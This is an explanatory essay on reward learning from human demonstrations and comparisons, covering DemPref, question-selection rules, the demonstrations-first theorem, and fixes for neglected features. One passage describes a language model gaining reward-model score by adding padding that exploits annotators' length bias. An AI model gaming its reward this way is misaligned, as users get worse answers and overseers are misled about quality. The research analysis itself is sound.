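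Demonstrators also have to watch everything at once. Merker and colleagues represent this by giving their simulated demonstrator a separate rationality coefficient for each feature. Someone who is busy avoiding the laptop might have a high coefficient for the laptop and a coefficient of zero for the bystander. The distance from the bystander is then unrelated to what the person wants. A learner that assumes a single coefficient can't distinguish failing to notice the bystander from not caring about the distance, and each further distracted demonstration raises the probability it assigns to not caring. People can overlook things in comparisons too, but the bystander is harder to overlook if the two motions differ in little else.

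Some teachers are still finding out what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several genres of film before discovering that they like thrillers best. A recommender that assumed this person knew their tastes from the start would misinterpret their early choices. The paper proves what an observer can infer from such a person's choices alone, under two assumptions about how the person learns.

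Under the weaker assumption, the person's average shortfall from the best option shrinks to zero over time, so the observer can do well by assuming that the person's latest choice is the best one. But no method can guarantee recovering the whole reward function, because someone who has settled on thrillers may never show whether comedies come second or last. Under the stronger assumption, the person's choices converge to the Boltzmann pattern, so the observer can infer the relative rewards from choice frequencies, and the early mistakes make up a shrinking share of the record. Inexperience is therefore unusual among systematic errors because more data removes it, provided the person improves and the record is long. Three demonstrations from a beginner are too few for this, since they cover only the early period.

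### What goes wrong when people compare

People can compare options without operating the controls, but the learner can still ask them questions they can't answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car learning its owner's preferred merging speed, which is known to be between 20 and 30 miles an hour. To split the range in half, the car asks whether the owner would prefer 24.9 or 25.1. Nobody can feel that difference, so the answer is nearly random. Asking about 21 and 29 would test the same dividing line, since anyone whose ideal speed is below 25 is closer to 21. If people dislike going too slowly about as much as going too fast, this question gives the same information and is much easier to answer. Errors on close comparisons are mostly random, and a learner with a Boltzmann-rational model can predict when they are likely.

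It is harder to know what people are judging when they watch a clip. Most methods assume they judge the partial return, the total reward within the clip. Suppose a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches the table. In one clip, it takes two steps towards the table, and in the other, it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that people are equally likely to pick either, although most would surely pick the first. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses a similar pair of clips to make this point.

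Knox and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), in which people judge the quality of the robot's decisions. When nothing happens by chance, their measure is

regret = best possible from the start of the clip − (reward during the clip + best possible from its end)

The two steps towards the table have a regret of 0. The two steps away have a regret of 4, because the robot wastes two steps and needs two more to get back. In tests with human preferences, the regret model predicted people's choices better than partial return did, and it led to better reward functions. Partial return is still the most common assumption, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) attributes its appeal to its simplicity and the amount of research that already relies on it. That paper also considers the opposite remedy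 of getting people to answer the way the learner expects.

If people judge by regret and the learner assumes partial return, it treats the quality of each decision as the reward for that step. This does little harm while the room stays the same, because in a deterministic world the mistaken reward differs from the true one only by potential shaping. But if a box then blocks the only short route to the table, the step into the box keeps its old perfect score of 0. Every detour scores less than 0, so a robot that follows these scores will push against the box forever.

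The two models agree on complete trajectories that start in the same place, as long as nothing happens by chance. A learner can therefore avoid the problem by showing only such trajectories, but it then gives up the extra information that fragments provide in theory. That advantage depends on knowing how people judge fragments.

When several people supply the comparisons, their answers may differ because they want different things. Suppose two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, about the rate Ouyang and colleagues reported for their contractors. Perhaps everyone wants the same thing and each person picks the better answer 84% of the time, or perhaps nobody errs but people split 84% to 16% on every question. Either would produce the same rate of agreement. Adding annotators would establish which answer is better in the first case, but in the second it would only give a more accurate count of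 the two camps, and a single reward function can't represent both. Asking people the same questions again, once they have forgotten their first answers, would help distinguish the two cases.

Annotators may also share a small bias towards some surface feature, such as length, which optimisation can amplify. Suppose that when two answers are equally good and one is 100 words longer, people choose the longer one 55% of the time. It would take several hundred comparisons to distinguish this bias from chance. With β = 1, a reward model that fits these choices gives an answer 0.2 points for each additional 100 words. If that rate holds for longer answers, a language model trained to score well can gain 1.2 points by adding 600 words of padding, as much as it would gain from an improvement in quality that wins 77% of comparisons.

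People may even answer strategically. Keurulainen, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning*, describe a car-shopping website that shows visitors two cars at a time and has them pick the one that suits them better. A visitor who notices that the site has classed them as a bargain hunter may choose answers to correct this instead of reporting which car they prefer. The Boltzmann-rational model leaves out this behaviour. Keurulainen and colleagues have only simulated it, so it isn't clear how often people do it.

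### What a wrong model of the person costs

A systematic error does much less damage if the learner knows about it. Chan, Critch and Dragan found in *Human irrationality* (2021) that irrational behaviour sometimes helped a learner that had the right model of it. Wrongly assuming that the person was Boltzmann-rational did far more harm than the irrationality itself. In one of their examples, a person in a gridworld looks at most four steps ahead, so they walk to a nearby reward without seeing another one farther away. A learner that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the distant reward can't be much better, while a learner that knows about the four-step limit draws no conclusion about it.

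A learner that doesn't know a person's biases can still estimate how reliable the person is. Ghosal and colleagues asked people to pursue a reward function that the learner already knew, then chose the β that best explained their feedback, fitting it separately for demonstrations and comparisons. In simulations with Boltzmann-rational people, a learner given four calibration tasks with five items of feedback each did about as well as one that knew the true β.

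They also found that overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. In the example of paths A and B, one answer should make the learner 65% confident if β is 10, but a learner that wrongly assumes a β of 50 will be 95% confident. Over five answers, the person will pick the wrong path more often than the right one about 24% of the time, and the learner will then be at least 95% sure of the wrong weights. If instead the true β is 50 and the learner assumes 10, it learns more slowly, needing five consistent answers to become as confident as it should have been after one.

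Fitting β also helped with some systematic errors. It improved results for simulated people who were short-sighted or who fixated on the most intense moment of an experience, although often not to the level of a learner with the correct model. It didn't help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. Lowering β makes the learner trust the person less, but it doesn't correct for the direction of their errors.

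Ghosal and colleagues then tested the method on seven people, using slippery controls for the demonstrations. Fitting β improved what the learner learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose between the channels, since a learner that overrates demonstrations will keep choosing them. Because the researchers made the demonstrations hard on purpose, the study can't show that demonstrations are usually the less reliable channel. They also acknowledge that it may be difficult to get people to pursue an assigned reward outside an experiment.

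No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how quickly small errors in the model lead to large errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues give one alarming result and one reassuring one, both for demonstrations only. They first prove that, when actions are continuous, for any set of demonstrations there is a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the learner's model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the one the learner infers. They construct this person by changing the probabilities of only the actions that appear in the data and leaving almost identical actions alone, a pattern that real biases are unlikely to follow.

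They then rule out such cases with an assumption. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better must never cause them to switch to vanilla. With this assumption, they prove that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

The model's error is the average difference between its predictions and the person's actual behaviour, taken over the situations the person visits. The constant c measures how sharply the person's behaviour distinguishes one reward from another. If c is small, even a slightly wrong model could allow a large error in the reward, so the guarantee is weaker than it first appears. The paper also gives a simple navigation problem in which the assumption fails.

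The experiments support the reassuring answer. In one gridworld, the robot moves in an unintended direction 30% of the time, but the simulated demonstrator thinks this happens less often. The demonstrator therefore heads past lava towards a distant goal when a nearby stopping point would be safer, which makes the goal look more valuable than it is. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the demonstrator's misconception grew. In Lunar Lander, Hong and colleagues built a model of the ten players from their demonstrations and blended it with a model of near-perfect play. The more closely the blend matched the players, the more accurate the inferred reward became. Together with the result from Chan and colleagues, this suggests that a badly wrong model of the person harms reward inference, but an imperfect one is still worth improving.

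### How much effort each channel takes

Merker and colleagues compared the effort of the two channels using the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that asks people to rate six kinds of demand, normally from 0 to 100. One group of 12 people answered comparison questions about simulated motions. Another 12, from an earlier study by the same team, gave kinesthetic demonstrations, moving the robot arm by hand.

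| Average rating | Comparisons | Kinesthetic demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 |

Only the difference in physical demand is statistically significant. Merker and colleagues conclude that comparisons remove the physical effort of moving the arm, and they report no evidence of increased cognitive workload. This is accurate, but the groups are too small for that lack of evidence to show that cognitive workload is equal. Based on the reported test statistics, the gap in the last row is compatible with comparisons being anywhere from about 15 points easier than demonstrations to about 9 points harder.

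The result is also limited to comparisons that come with explanations of what the robot is unsure about. Both groups received these explanations, which significantly reduced the workload within the comparison study, so comparisons without them would probably feel harder. The large gap in the first row is weak evidence about other interfaces, because a joystick or a keyboard would remove much of the physical demand of demonstrating. Writing an answer for a language model takes a different kind of effort from judging one.

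### Are demonstrations noisy and comparisons fine-grained?

Bıyık and colleagues call demonstrations noisy and preferences fine-grained. "Noisy" fairly describes demonstrations when people steer a robot with many joints through awkward controls, but the noise depends on the controls and isn't a general property of demonstrations. The word is also misleading about the errors that matter most. The students in the driving simulator and the Lunar Lander players made systematic errors, not random ones. A learner that treats these errors as noise will lower β and collect more data, which won't correct them.

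Comparisons are fine-grained in the sense that a well-chosen one isolates a single feature more cleanly than a demonstrator can be expected to. But people answer less reliably as the options become more similar, so a learner has to pin down a fine distinction with several coarse questions. Switching from demonstrations to comparisons is most useful when people know what they want but can't produce it. If they misjudge the gap to the laptop or share a taste for long answers, a reward learned from comparisons will contain the same error as one learned from demonstrations.

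## Why ask for demonstrations first?

A learner that chooses its own comparisons can pick the ones that most reduce its uncertainty, but it needs a rough estimate of what the person wants to choose well. A demonstration can supply that estimate. Bıyık and colleagues developed this informational argument for gathering demonstrations first into an algorithm and a theorem. The algorithm is DemPref, which Palan and colleagues had introduced a year earlier with a different rule for choosing questions.

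### How DemPref works

DemPref has four steps, and it repeats the last three:

1. The person gives one or more demonstrations, and the learner turns them into a prior over the weights w.
2. The learner looks for the comparison with the greatest information gain, after subtracting what the question costs the person.
3. If even the best comparison costs more than it is worth, the learner stops.
4. Otherwise the person answers, the learner updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, and it goes back to step 2.

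The prior gives each w a probability proportional to

exp(β_D w · [Φ(ξ₁) + Φ(ξ₂) + …])

where ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on are the demonstrations and β_D is the rationality coefficient for demonstrating. In most of their simulations Bıyık and colleagues set β_D to 0.02, which treats demonstrations as very noisy.

This expression is the numerator of the Boltzmann-rational formula. DemPref drops the denominator, which saves a lot of computation but changes the result, because the denominator depends on w. In the first example, a demonstration of path A meant that the weight on the person was between 1 and 1.5 times the weight on the laptop. The DemPref prior instead peaks at a ratio of 3, where w points in the same direction as A's features (0.6 and 0.2). A robot with those weights would choose path C over the demonstrated path A. Comparisons can correct this error because the prior doesn't rule out any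 weights, but more demonstrations of A would only push the prior further in the same direction.

### Choosing the next question

The information gain of a comparison is, as before, the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own. A good question is therefore one whose answer the learner can't predict but the person can easily give. The posterior has no simple formula, so the learner represents it with a random sample of weights. It calculates the probability of each answer under each sampled w, then averages over the samples. In most of the tests with this rule, the learner made this calculation for 500,000 random pairs of motions that the researchers had generated in advance.

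Planning a whole sequence of questions would be better than choosing them one by one, but in general the computation is intractable. DemPref therefore chooses greedily, picking the best next question without looking further ahead.

Palan and colleagues chose questions with an older rule called volume removal. When the learner applies Bayes' rule to an answer, the total of its probabilities drops below one until it rescales them. Volume removal picks the question with the largest expected drop. For a choice between two motions, the expected drop is 2p(1 − p), where p is the learner's estimate of the chance that the person picks the first motion. The expected drop is greatest, at 0.5, when p is one half.

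Suppose the learner shows the person the same motion twice. The person picks each copy half the time, whatever they want, so their answer halves the probability of every w. This removes half of the total, the most that any two-way question can remove. But rescaling then restores the original probabilities, so the learner has learned nothing. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options is always among the best by this rule.

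The table shows the results of applying both rules to the eight equally likely reward functions from earlier. The person answers correctly 95% of the time, except when the motions are identical.

| Question | Learner's uncertainty (bits) | Person's own uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical motions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Splits the eight in half | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
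| Singles out one of the eight | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| All eight rank the same motion higher | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.10 |

Volume removal scores the identical motions as highly as the best question, and higher than a lopsided question that would teach the learner something.

Learners that use volume removal have nevertheless worked fairly well. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, explains that they work because their search is imperfect. Finding the best pair of motions is a hard optimisation problem, so the search usually settles on a pair that is only better than its near neighbours, and a more thorough search would produce worse questions.

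Another remedy is to let people answer "about equal". Identical motions then no longer get the top score, but still come close. With the settings in the paper by Bıyık and colleagues, people would call identical motions "about equal" 46% of the time, which gives a score of 0.64 out of a possible 0.67. A pair that splits the candidates cleanly, so that nobody calls it "about equal", scores only 0.5.

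To compare the rules, Bıyık and colleagues ran simulated people through four tasks, 100 times each: an abstract control problem, a driving simulator, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a seven-jointed Fetch robot arm that has to reach a goal. On every task, the learner approached the true weights faster with information gain, whether or not people could answer "about equal". The simulated people also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain, especially to the early questions.

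The researchers then tested the rules on people, 15 in the driving and tossing simulators and 12 with a physical Fetch arm. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, half from each rule. People rated the information-gain questions as easier on every task. In the two simulators, they also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart and preferred the resulting behaviour. Everyone had first ranked the features by importance to encourage consistent answers, so people without that preparation might find both kinds of question harder.

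Habibian and colleagues, cited by Bıyık and colleagues, found that easy questions can make people think the robot has understood less than it has.

### Deciding when to stop

DemPref subtracts a penalty for each question from the question's information gain, so it measures the penalty in bits. The penalty can represent the time the question takes, how many similar questions the person has already answered, or how hard the question is to interpret. Somebody has to decide how many bits a minute of the person's time is worth, and the theory includes no method for choosing that number.

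In one set of simulations, Bıyık and colleagues assigned each question a penalty, which was smaller if the two motions differed much more in one feature than in any other, since people may find such pairs easier to interpret. They tuned the overall size of the penalties on 100 simulated people and tested it on another 100. The learner stopped asking questions close to the point where total information gain minus total penalty was greatest. Using the same penalty for every question gave similar results.

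### The order theorem

The theorem compares two learners that receive the same demonstrations and ask the same number of questions. One sees the demonstrations before choosing its questions, the other after. According to the theorem, if people's demonstrations are Boltzmann-rational, the learner that sees them first gains at least as much information about w as the other.

The proof relies on the chain rule for information: what two pieces of data reveal together is what one reveals alone plus what the other adds to it. Write I(w; x) for the information that x gives about w, and I(w; x | y) for what x adds for someone who already knows y. The two totals are then

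demonstrations first: I(w; demos) + I(w; answers to questions chosen *with* the demos | demos)

questions first: I(w; demos) + I(w; answers to questions chosen *without* the demos | demos)

The total information doesn't depend on the order in which we count the data, so we can count the demonstrations first in both cases, even though they arrive last in the bottom line. The term I(w; demos) then cancels, leaving a comparison between two sets of questions, each judged by the information it adds once the demonstrations are known. The learner that already had the demonstrations when it chose its questions could have asked the other learner's questions, but it chose its own because their expected information was higher. Bıyık and colleagues conclude that it gains at least as much information as the other learner.

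A made-up example shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose the reward function is equally likely to be A, B, C or D, so the learner starts with two bits of uncertainty. A demonstration will reveal only whether the reward is in {A, B} or in {C, D}. The learner may also ask one question, either "is it A?" or "is it C?", and the person never makes mistakes.

If the demonstration comes first, it gives the learner one bit: whether the reward is in {A, B} or {C, D}. The learner then asks "is it A?" in the first case and "is it C?" in the second. The answer gives a second bit, which identifies the reward.

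If the question comes first, the learner has to guess which pair of rewards to ask about. Suppose it asks "is it A?". If the reward is A or B, the answer and the demonstration together identify it. If the reward is C or D, the answer is no and the demonstration only narrows the reward to {C, D}. This happens half the time and leaves the learner one bit short, so the average total is 1.5 bits. Knowing that a demonstration is coming doesn't help, because "is it C?" has the same problem. Putting the demonstration first avoids this because the learner can choose its question based on what the demonstration showed, while the demonstration isn't chosen to suit the question.

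In this example, the demonstration adds one bit if it comes first but only 0.69 bits if it follows the question. Bıyık and colleagues explain their theorem partly by saying that a demonstration gives the same information whenever it arrives. This is true only if we hold the learner's other knowledge fixed, as Bıyık adds in the later version.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof requires only a passive source and an active one, so Bıyık and colleagues point out that their result generalises to using passive sources before active ones. If someone has already recorded a thousand comparisons, the learner should use them before it asks its first question, for the same reason that it should start with demonstrations. Demonstrations that the learner can request, perhaps from a starting point of its choice, are an active source, so the theorem doesn't settle the order. With several active sources,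 Bıyık and colleagues expect the best order to depend on how informative each one is and how much effort it takes.

The advantage also disappears if the learner doesn't use what it knows to choose its comparisons. If it asks the same questions whatever the demonstrations contain, the posterior is the same whether demonstrations or comparisons come first, because Bayes' rule multiplies the same likelihoods. A project that picks its comparisons at random therefore gains no extra information about the reward by collecting demonstrations first.

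The theorem compares two ways of ordering the same data, so it can't show that a demonstration is worth collecting. If a demonstration takes as long as six comparisons, as in the earlier example, the learner might do better with six more comparisons and no demonstration.

A further assumption is that the learner's likelihoods are right. Information gain is an average over the outcomes the learner expects, based on its model of the person. If the joystick slips and a demonstration passes close to the laptop, a learner that trusts the demonstration too much becomes nearly sure that the laptop doesn't matter. It then expects to learn very little by asking about the laptop, so it asks about something else. A learner that had started with questions would probably have asked about the laptop. DemPref can't fully satisfy this assumption even with ideal demonstrators, because its prior leaves out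 the denominator.

The proof also assumes that the demonstration would be the same whenever it was collected. But people may demonstrate better after watching fifteen pairs of motions and seeing what the arm can do. If so, a later demonstration would be more informative, which could outweigh the benefit of better-aimed questions.

Finally, the theorem needs rewording if questions have different costs. With a single question, starting with the demonstration still gives at least as much information *minus cost*, but it may give less information, because seeing the demonstration may lead the learner to a lower-cost question that reveals slightly less. Bıyık and colleagues state that the theorem still holds, and Bıyık reasons that the total cost is the same in either order, but that is guaranteed only if every question has the same cost.

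### Does the proof work for several greedy questions?

The crucial step in the proof is that a learner that has seen the demonstrations could have asked the other learner's questions, so it must do at least as well. This follows immediately if the learner asks only one question, because it picks the question with the greatest gain. It also follows immediately if the learner plans its whole sequence of questions optimally, because the best plan can't be worse than any other.

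DemPref does neither. It asks several questions and picks each one greedily, taking whichever looks most informative at the time, and a series chosen this way can be less informative overall than another series. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in their paper that choosing questions greedily by information gain has no theoretical guarantee. Yet in their proof they assert, without further argument, that a greedy series chosen after the demonstrations is at least as informative as one chosen before. Bıyık explicitly describes the questions as greedy and uses the same inequality.

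The inequality can fail, as another made-up example shows. There are again four equally likely rewards, but the demonstration is now a noisy guide to the exact reward. The person produces the best trajectory for the true reward half the time, and the best trajectory for each of the other three a sixth of the time. The learner may ask two questions, which the person answers without error. It can ask whether the true reward is a particular one of the four, or whether it is in a particular pair.

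If the questions come first, the greedy learner first asks whether the reward is one of a pair, such as A or B, because the answer splits the candidates evenly and gives a full bit. Its next question separates the two that remain. The learner has then gained all 2 bits and knows the reward, so the demonstration adds no information.

Suppose the demonstration comes first and points to D. The probability of D rises to one half, and A, B and C have a sixth each. "Is it D?" is now an even split and yields one bit, while asking about any pair yields only 0.92, so the greedy learner asks "is it D?". Half the time the answer is no, which leaves three equally likely candidates and one question. That question can single out one of the three, but two times out of three the learner is left with a pair it can't tell apart. Overall, it ends up one bit short a third of the time, so it gains 1.67 bits on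 average, compared with 2 bits when the questions came first.

The loss in this example occurs because a greedy learner uses its first question to check the guess it considers most likely. The demonstration is not misleading, and the learner interprets it correctly. A learner that planned both questions together would have asked about two pairs and gained the full 2 bits in either order.

The theorem therefore holds for a single question and for optimally planned questions, but not in general for several questions chosen greedily. DemPref may still be a good method, since the loss is only a third of a bit in an example designed to produce a loss, and greedy choices often work well. But we need experiments to find out whether demonstrations should come first for a learner of this kind.

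The stopping rule has a similar problem. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a learner should stop exactly when no question's expected information outweighs the burden of asking it. Their proof relies on the claim that further data can only reduce the information a question would provide, so a question that isn't worth asking now never will be. This holds on average for a question fixed in advance, but a particular answer can make another question more informative. In the original example, the expected information from "is it A?" is 0.81 bits at the start and rises to 1 bit once the learner knows that the reward is in {A, B}.

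Suppose the learner can ask whether the reward is in {A, B}, with a penalty of 1.10 bits, or ask "is it A?" or "is it C?", with a penalty of 0.82 bits each. Each question's penalty is larger than the information the learner expects from it, so under the rule the learner stops. But if it asks about the pair, then asks about A if the answer is yes or C if the answer is no, it gains 2 bits for a total penalty of 1.92 bits. The rule is still sensible for a greedy learner and worked well in the simulations, but it can end the questioning too early.

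### Early experiments with simulated people

The experiments with DemPref date from 2019 and 2020, and their tasks had between three and six known features. Most used simulated people, whose true weights the researchers knew. The researchers measured success by alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and the true ones, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

Palan and colleagues first tested whether demonstrations help. They gave the learner zero, one or three demonstrations, followed by comparisons chosen by volume removal. They did this on a driving simulator, the Lunar Lander game and a simulated Fetch arm, and ran each condition eight times. A planning program produced the demonstrations by optimising the true reward.

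One demonstration followed by 10 comparisons brought the learner as close to the true weights as 30 comparisons alone in the driving simulator, 35 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Fetch arm. A single demonstration therefore replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons. (The paper describes runs of 25 comparisons, so the figures of 30 and 35 must come from longer runs or from extrapolation.)

Three demonstrations were not always better than one. They were better on Lunar Lander, but in the driving simulator they were better only for about the first ten comparisons. On the Fetch arm, the learner did worse with three demonstrations than with one, although still better than with none. Palan and colleagues blame the quality of the demonstrations. They argue that good ones are harder to produce on the Fetch arm, and that several poor ones make the learner more confident in the wrong weights.

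The missing denominator could have had the same effect. The prior adds up the features of all the demonstrations, so three demonstrations shift it about three times as much as one, and the shift can be in the wrong direction even if the demonstrations are perfect. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Palan and colleagues recommend using a single demonstration, which helped on all three tasks.

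They also tested keeping the demonstration among the options in every question until the person preferred something else, which they call iterated correction. To vary the demonstration's quality, they generated 100 demonstrations and picked the best and the worst.

| Comparisons needed *without* iterated correction to match 10 with it | Driving simulator | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 100 demonstrations | Far more than 25 | About 20 |
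| Best of 100 demonstrations | About 20 | About 15 |

The benefit was greater when the demonstration was poor, perhaps because the learner could soon find a better motion to replace it. The benefit was smallest for Lunar Lander with the best demonstration, where the difference was not statistically significant. These questions are informative partly because people rank all the options. In a separate test without demonstrations, the learner did as well when the simulated person ranked three motions as when they picked the best of five.

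### The test of the order itself

Only one of the experiments compares the two orders directly. Bıyık and colleagues used the same four tasks as in their test of the selection rules, with 100 randomly drawn reward functions for each. In one condition, the learner received one demonstration and then asked 15 questions, chosen by information gain. In another, it chose its questions without the demonstration, and after each answer the researchers calculated what it would have learned if it had received the demonstration then. In a third, it never received the demonstration.

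Alignment was consistently higher when the demonstration came first, but the differences were small, especially on the Fetch arm. Bıyık and colleagues suggest the differences were smaller there because the Fetch task has fewer features. The learner without a demonstration did much worse than the other two, particularly in the first few questions. So in these tasks, having a demonstration mattered much more than when it arrived.

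The small difference is also close to the largest this design could have produced. The researchers used only one demonstration because with more, both orders did well and the gap became very small. The demonstration was the highest-scoring trajectory in a large precomputed set, with no joystick wobble or distraction, and the simulated person answered the comparisons exactly as the learner's model predicted. This is a fair test of the theorem, and it also covers the case the proof doesn't, since the learner was greedy and asked 15 questions. But it doesn't show which order is better when the demonstrations are biased, as real people's often are.

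### The study with real people

Palan and colleagues asked 15 people, six of whom had some experience of robotics, to train a physical Fetch arm. The arm had to get as close as possible to a goal while avoiding a block and staying low over the table. Each person used two systems, in varying order. With one, they gave five demonstrations by steering the arm from a keyboard, and the learner inferred the reward from those alone. With the other, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparisons chosen by volume removal. The researchers chose these numbers because, in tests with a simulated person, both systems came about equally close to the true reward weights.

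The arm then learned to act on each reward function in simulation, and the participants watched it perform the task in a slightly different layout. They judged the arm trained with DemPref to be better at the task (p = 0.0201) and would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.0201). The arm trained on demonstrations alone often didn't reach for the goal. Its reward function put too much weight on avoiding the block, and in one of the test layouts the block was closer than it had been in training, so staying away from the block earned more reward than finishing the task.

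This is good evidence that, for people who struggle with the controls, 15 comparisons help more than four extra demonstrations. It isn't evidence about which to gather first, because nobody in the study answered comparisons before demonstrating or used comparisons alone. The result may also depend on the keyboard. A simulated person demonstrates far better than someone steering seven joints with a few keys, so two systems evenly matched in simulation were probably not evenly matched for the participants.

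Although many participants complained about the controls, they didn't rate DemPref as significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). Several mentioned the wait for questions. The computer took about 45 seconds to generate each one, or about 11 minutes for all 15, and couldn't prepare them in advance because each depended on the previous answers. A Stanford AI Lab post about the study quotes one participant who found the demonstrations-only system faster overall. Another had trouble understanding the comparison questions and wanted the robot to point out, for example, which motion avoided the block better.

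## When does starting from demonstrations mislead the learner?

Poor demonstrations can make a learner confident in the wrong weights. Palan and colleagues suspected this had happened on the simulated Fetch arm. The cup example shows how it can happen even when the teacher steers well.

Suppose a teacher cares about the cup's distance from both the laptop and the bystander, but watches only the laptop while steering. Each path either keeps clear of an object or passes close to it. The learner starts by giving each distance a 50% chance of mattering. It assumes that a teacher keeps clear of an object 90% of the time if they care about its distance, and 50% of the time if they don't.

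The teacher gives ten demonstrations. Nine keep clear of the laptop, but only five keep clear of the bystander, because the teacher wasn't looking. To update its belief about the bystander, the learner compares how likely those five clear and five close paths are under each assumption:

(0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵) / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

The probability that the bystander matters therefore falls from 50% to 0.6%. The same calculation gives a 97.5% probability that the laptop matters. The learner is right about the laptop, but it is also almost certain that the bystander doesn't matter, which is false.

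Comparisons can undo this, but slowly. Suppose the learner shows the teacher two paths that differ only in their distance from the bystander, and the teacher picks the farther one 90% of the time. Each such choice multiplies the learner's odds that the bystander matters by 1.8. Getting back to even odds, where the learner would have started without any demonstrations, takes nine such choices in a row, or about 14 answers if one in ten favors the closer path.

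A learner that picks questions by information gain may not ask for this comparison, because the expected gain drops from 0.15 bits at even odds to 0.003 bits after the ten demonstrations. If each question carries a penalty, DemPref's stopping rule may end the questioning before this comparison comes up.

The learner could respond by treating every demonstration as noisier. The table shows what happens if it assumes that a teacher who cares about the bystander keeps clear of them only 60% of the time, or if it somehow knows that the teacher ignored the bystander.

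| What the learner assumes | Probability that the laptop matters | Probability that the bystander matters |
|---|---|---|
| A caring teacher keeps clear 90% of the time | 97.5% | 0.6% |
| A caring teacher keeps clear 60% of the time | 80% | 45% |
| 90% for the laptop, and no attention to the bystander | 97.5% | 50% |

Lowering the rationality coefficient for everything removes most of the false belief, but it also discards good evidence about the laptop.

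### Telling neglect from indifference

To get the result in the last row, the learner has to know what the teacher neglected. Demonstrations alone can't reveal this, even if the learner gives each feature its own rationality coefficient. The probability of a demonstration is then proportional to

exp(β₁w₁Φ₁ + β₂w₂Φ₂ + …)

Each β appears only multiplied by its w. If the product for the bystander is zero, the teacher either didn't care about the bystander (w = 0) or didn't pay attention (β = 0), and more demonstrations of the same kind can't show which.

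Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, first look for the features that raise this question, which are the ones the teacher seems to have neglected. If a teacher attends to the laptop but not the bystander, the cup passes the laptop at a similar distance every time, while its distance from the bystander varies a lot. To decide what counts as a lot, they simulate teachers for each possible combination of attended features, and record how much each feature varies when the teacher attends to it and when the teacher doesn't. The learner then picks the combination of neglected features that best explains the real demonstrations.

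Large variation in a feature still doesn't show whether the teacher minds, so the method uses GPT-5.2, a language model, to judge whether a typical person would consider the feature necessary for the task. The learner treats a feature as underspecified if it varies a lot and GPT-5.2 judges it necessary.

This can miss bad teaching because a teacher can be consistently wrong. If a teacher always misjudges the gap to the laptop by the same 8 centimetres, the distances will be steady and the learner will conclude that the teacher taught the feature well. A feature may also vary little because the layout left the teacher no choice, and it will then look well taught unless the simulated teachers faced the same layout.

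### Repairing the prior

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the same team uses this diagnosis to correct the prior before the first comparison. Merker and colleagues summarise the learner's beliefs after the demonstrations as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with a mean and a spread for each weight, and then edit this distribution according to the type of feature.

| Type of feature | Example | Belief before the first comparison |
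|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Distance to the laptop | Whatever the demonstrations suggested |
| Underspecified | Distance to the bystander | Flat, so no weight is favoured |
| Irrelevant | Distance to the apple | Centred on zero |

The language model labels each feature ten times. If all ten labels are "irrelevant", the learner constrains that feature's weight to near zero about as tightly as it constrains a typical weight from the well-taught group. If only six are, the constraint is 60% as tight, measured by precision (one divided by the variance).

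The learner then chooses comparisons by information gain, as usual. It selects comparisons about the bystander without special instruction, because that is where it is now most uncertain. In the example with ten demonstrations, resetting the bystander to even odds raises the expected information gain of the neglected comparison from 0.003 bits back to 0.15 bits.

Before the comparisons, the robot also tells the teacher that it is uncertain about the distance to the bystander and asks the teacher to focus on that. The learner then interprets each answer as if it depended only on the features the robot named. One participant in the Fetch study had wanted similar help.

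### How well the repair works

Merker and colleagues tested the edited prior, which they call the informed prior, on the coffee task and on a similar task in which the arm carries a sharp utensil past a stove and a person. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two of the four relevant features, which made 20 cases across the two tasks. The standard approach used the unedited prior from the demonstrations. The researchers scored each learner by the true reward of the 20 motions it ranked highest.

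Averaged over all cases, the informed prior scored 13.0% higher than the standard approach after five comparisons and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four comparisons on the stove task, when the teacher had ignored both the distance to the person and which way the utensil pointed.

The improvement must come from the edits, because replacing the original posterior with a Gaussian alone made the learner slightly worse. Editing only the irrelevant features helped, but less than the full method. A learner that kept the false prior but aimed its comparisons at the underspecified features also recovered the reward more slowly than one with the informed prior. Asking about the right feature is therefore not enough if the learner starts out nearly sure of the wrong answer.

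If the method wrongly labels a well-taught feature as underspecified, it throws away good evidence, which leaves the learner at a disadvantage until the comparisons replace that evidence.

Explanations had a more mixed effect in simulation. When the teacher had neglected one feature, they helped at first, but performance declined with more answers. An answer that depends only on the bystander shows that distance from the bystander matters, but not how much it matters compared with the laptop. The weights also have a limited total length, so as the weight on the bystander grows, the others have to shrink. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction once the learner has resolved the neglected feature, but they haven't tested when to do this.

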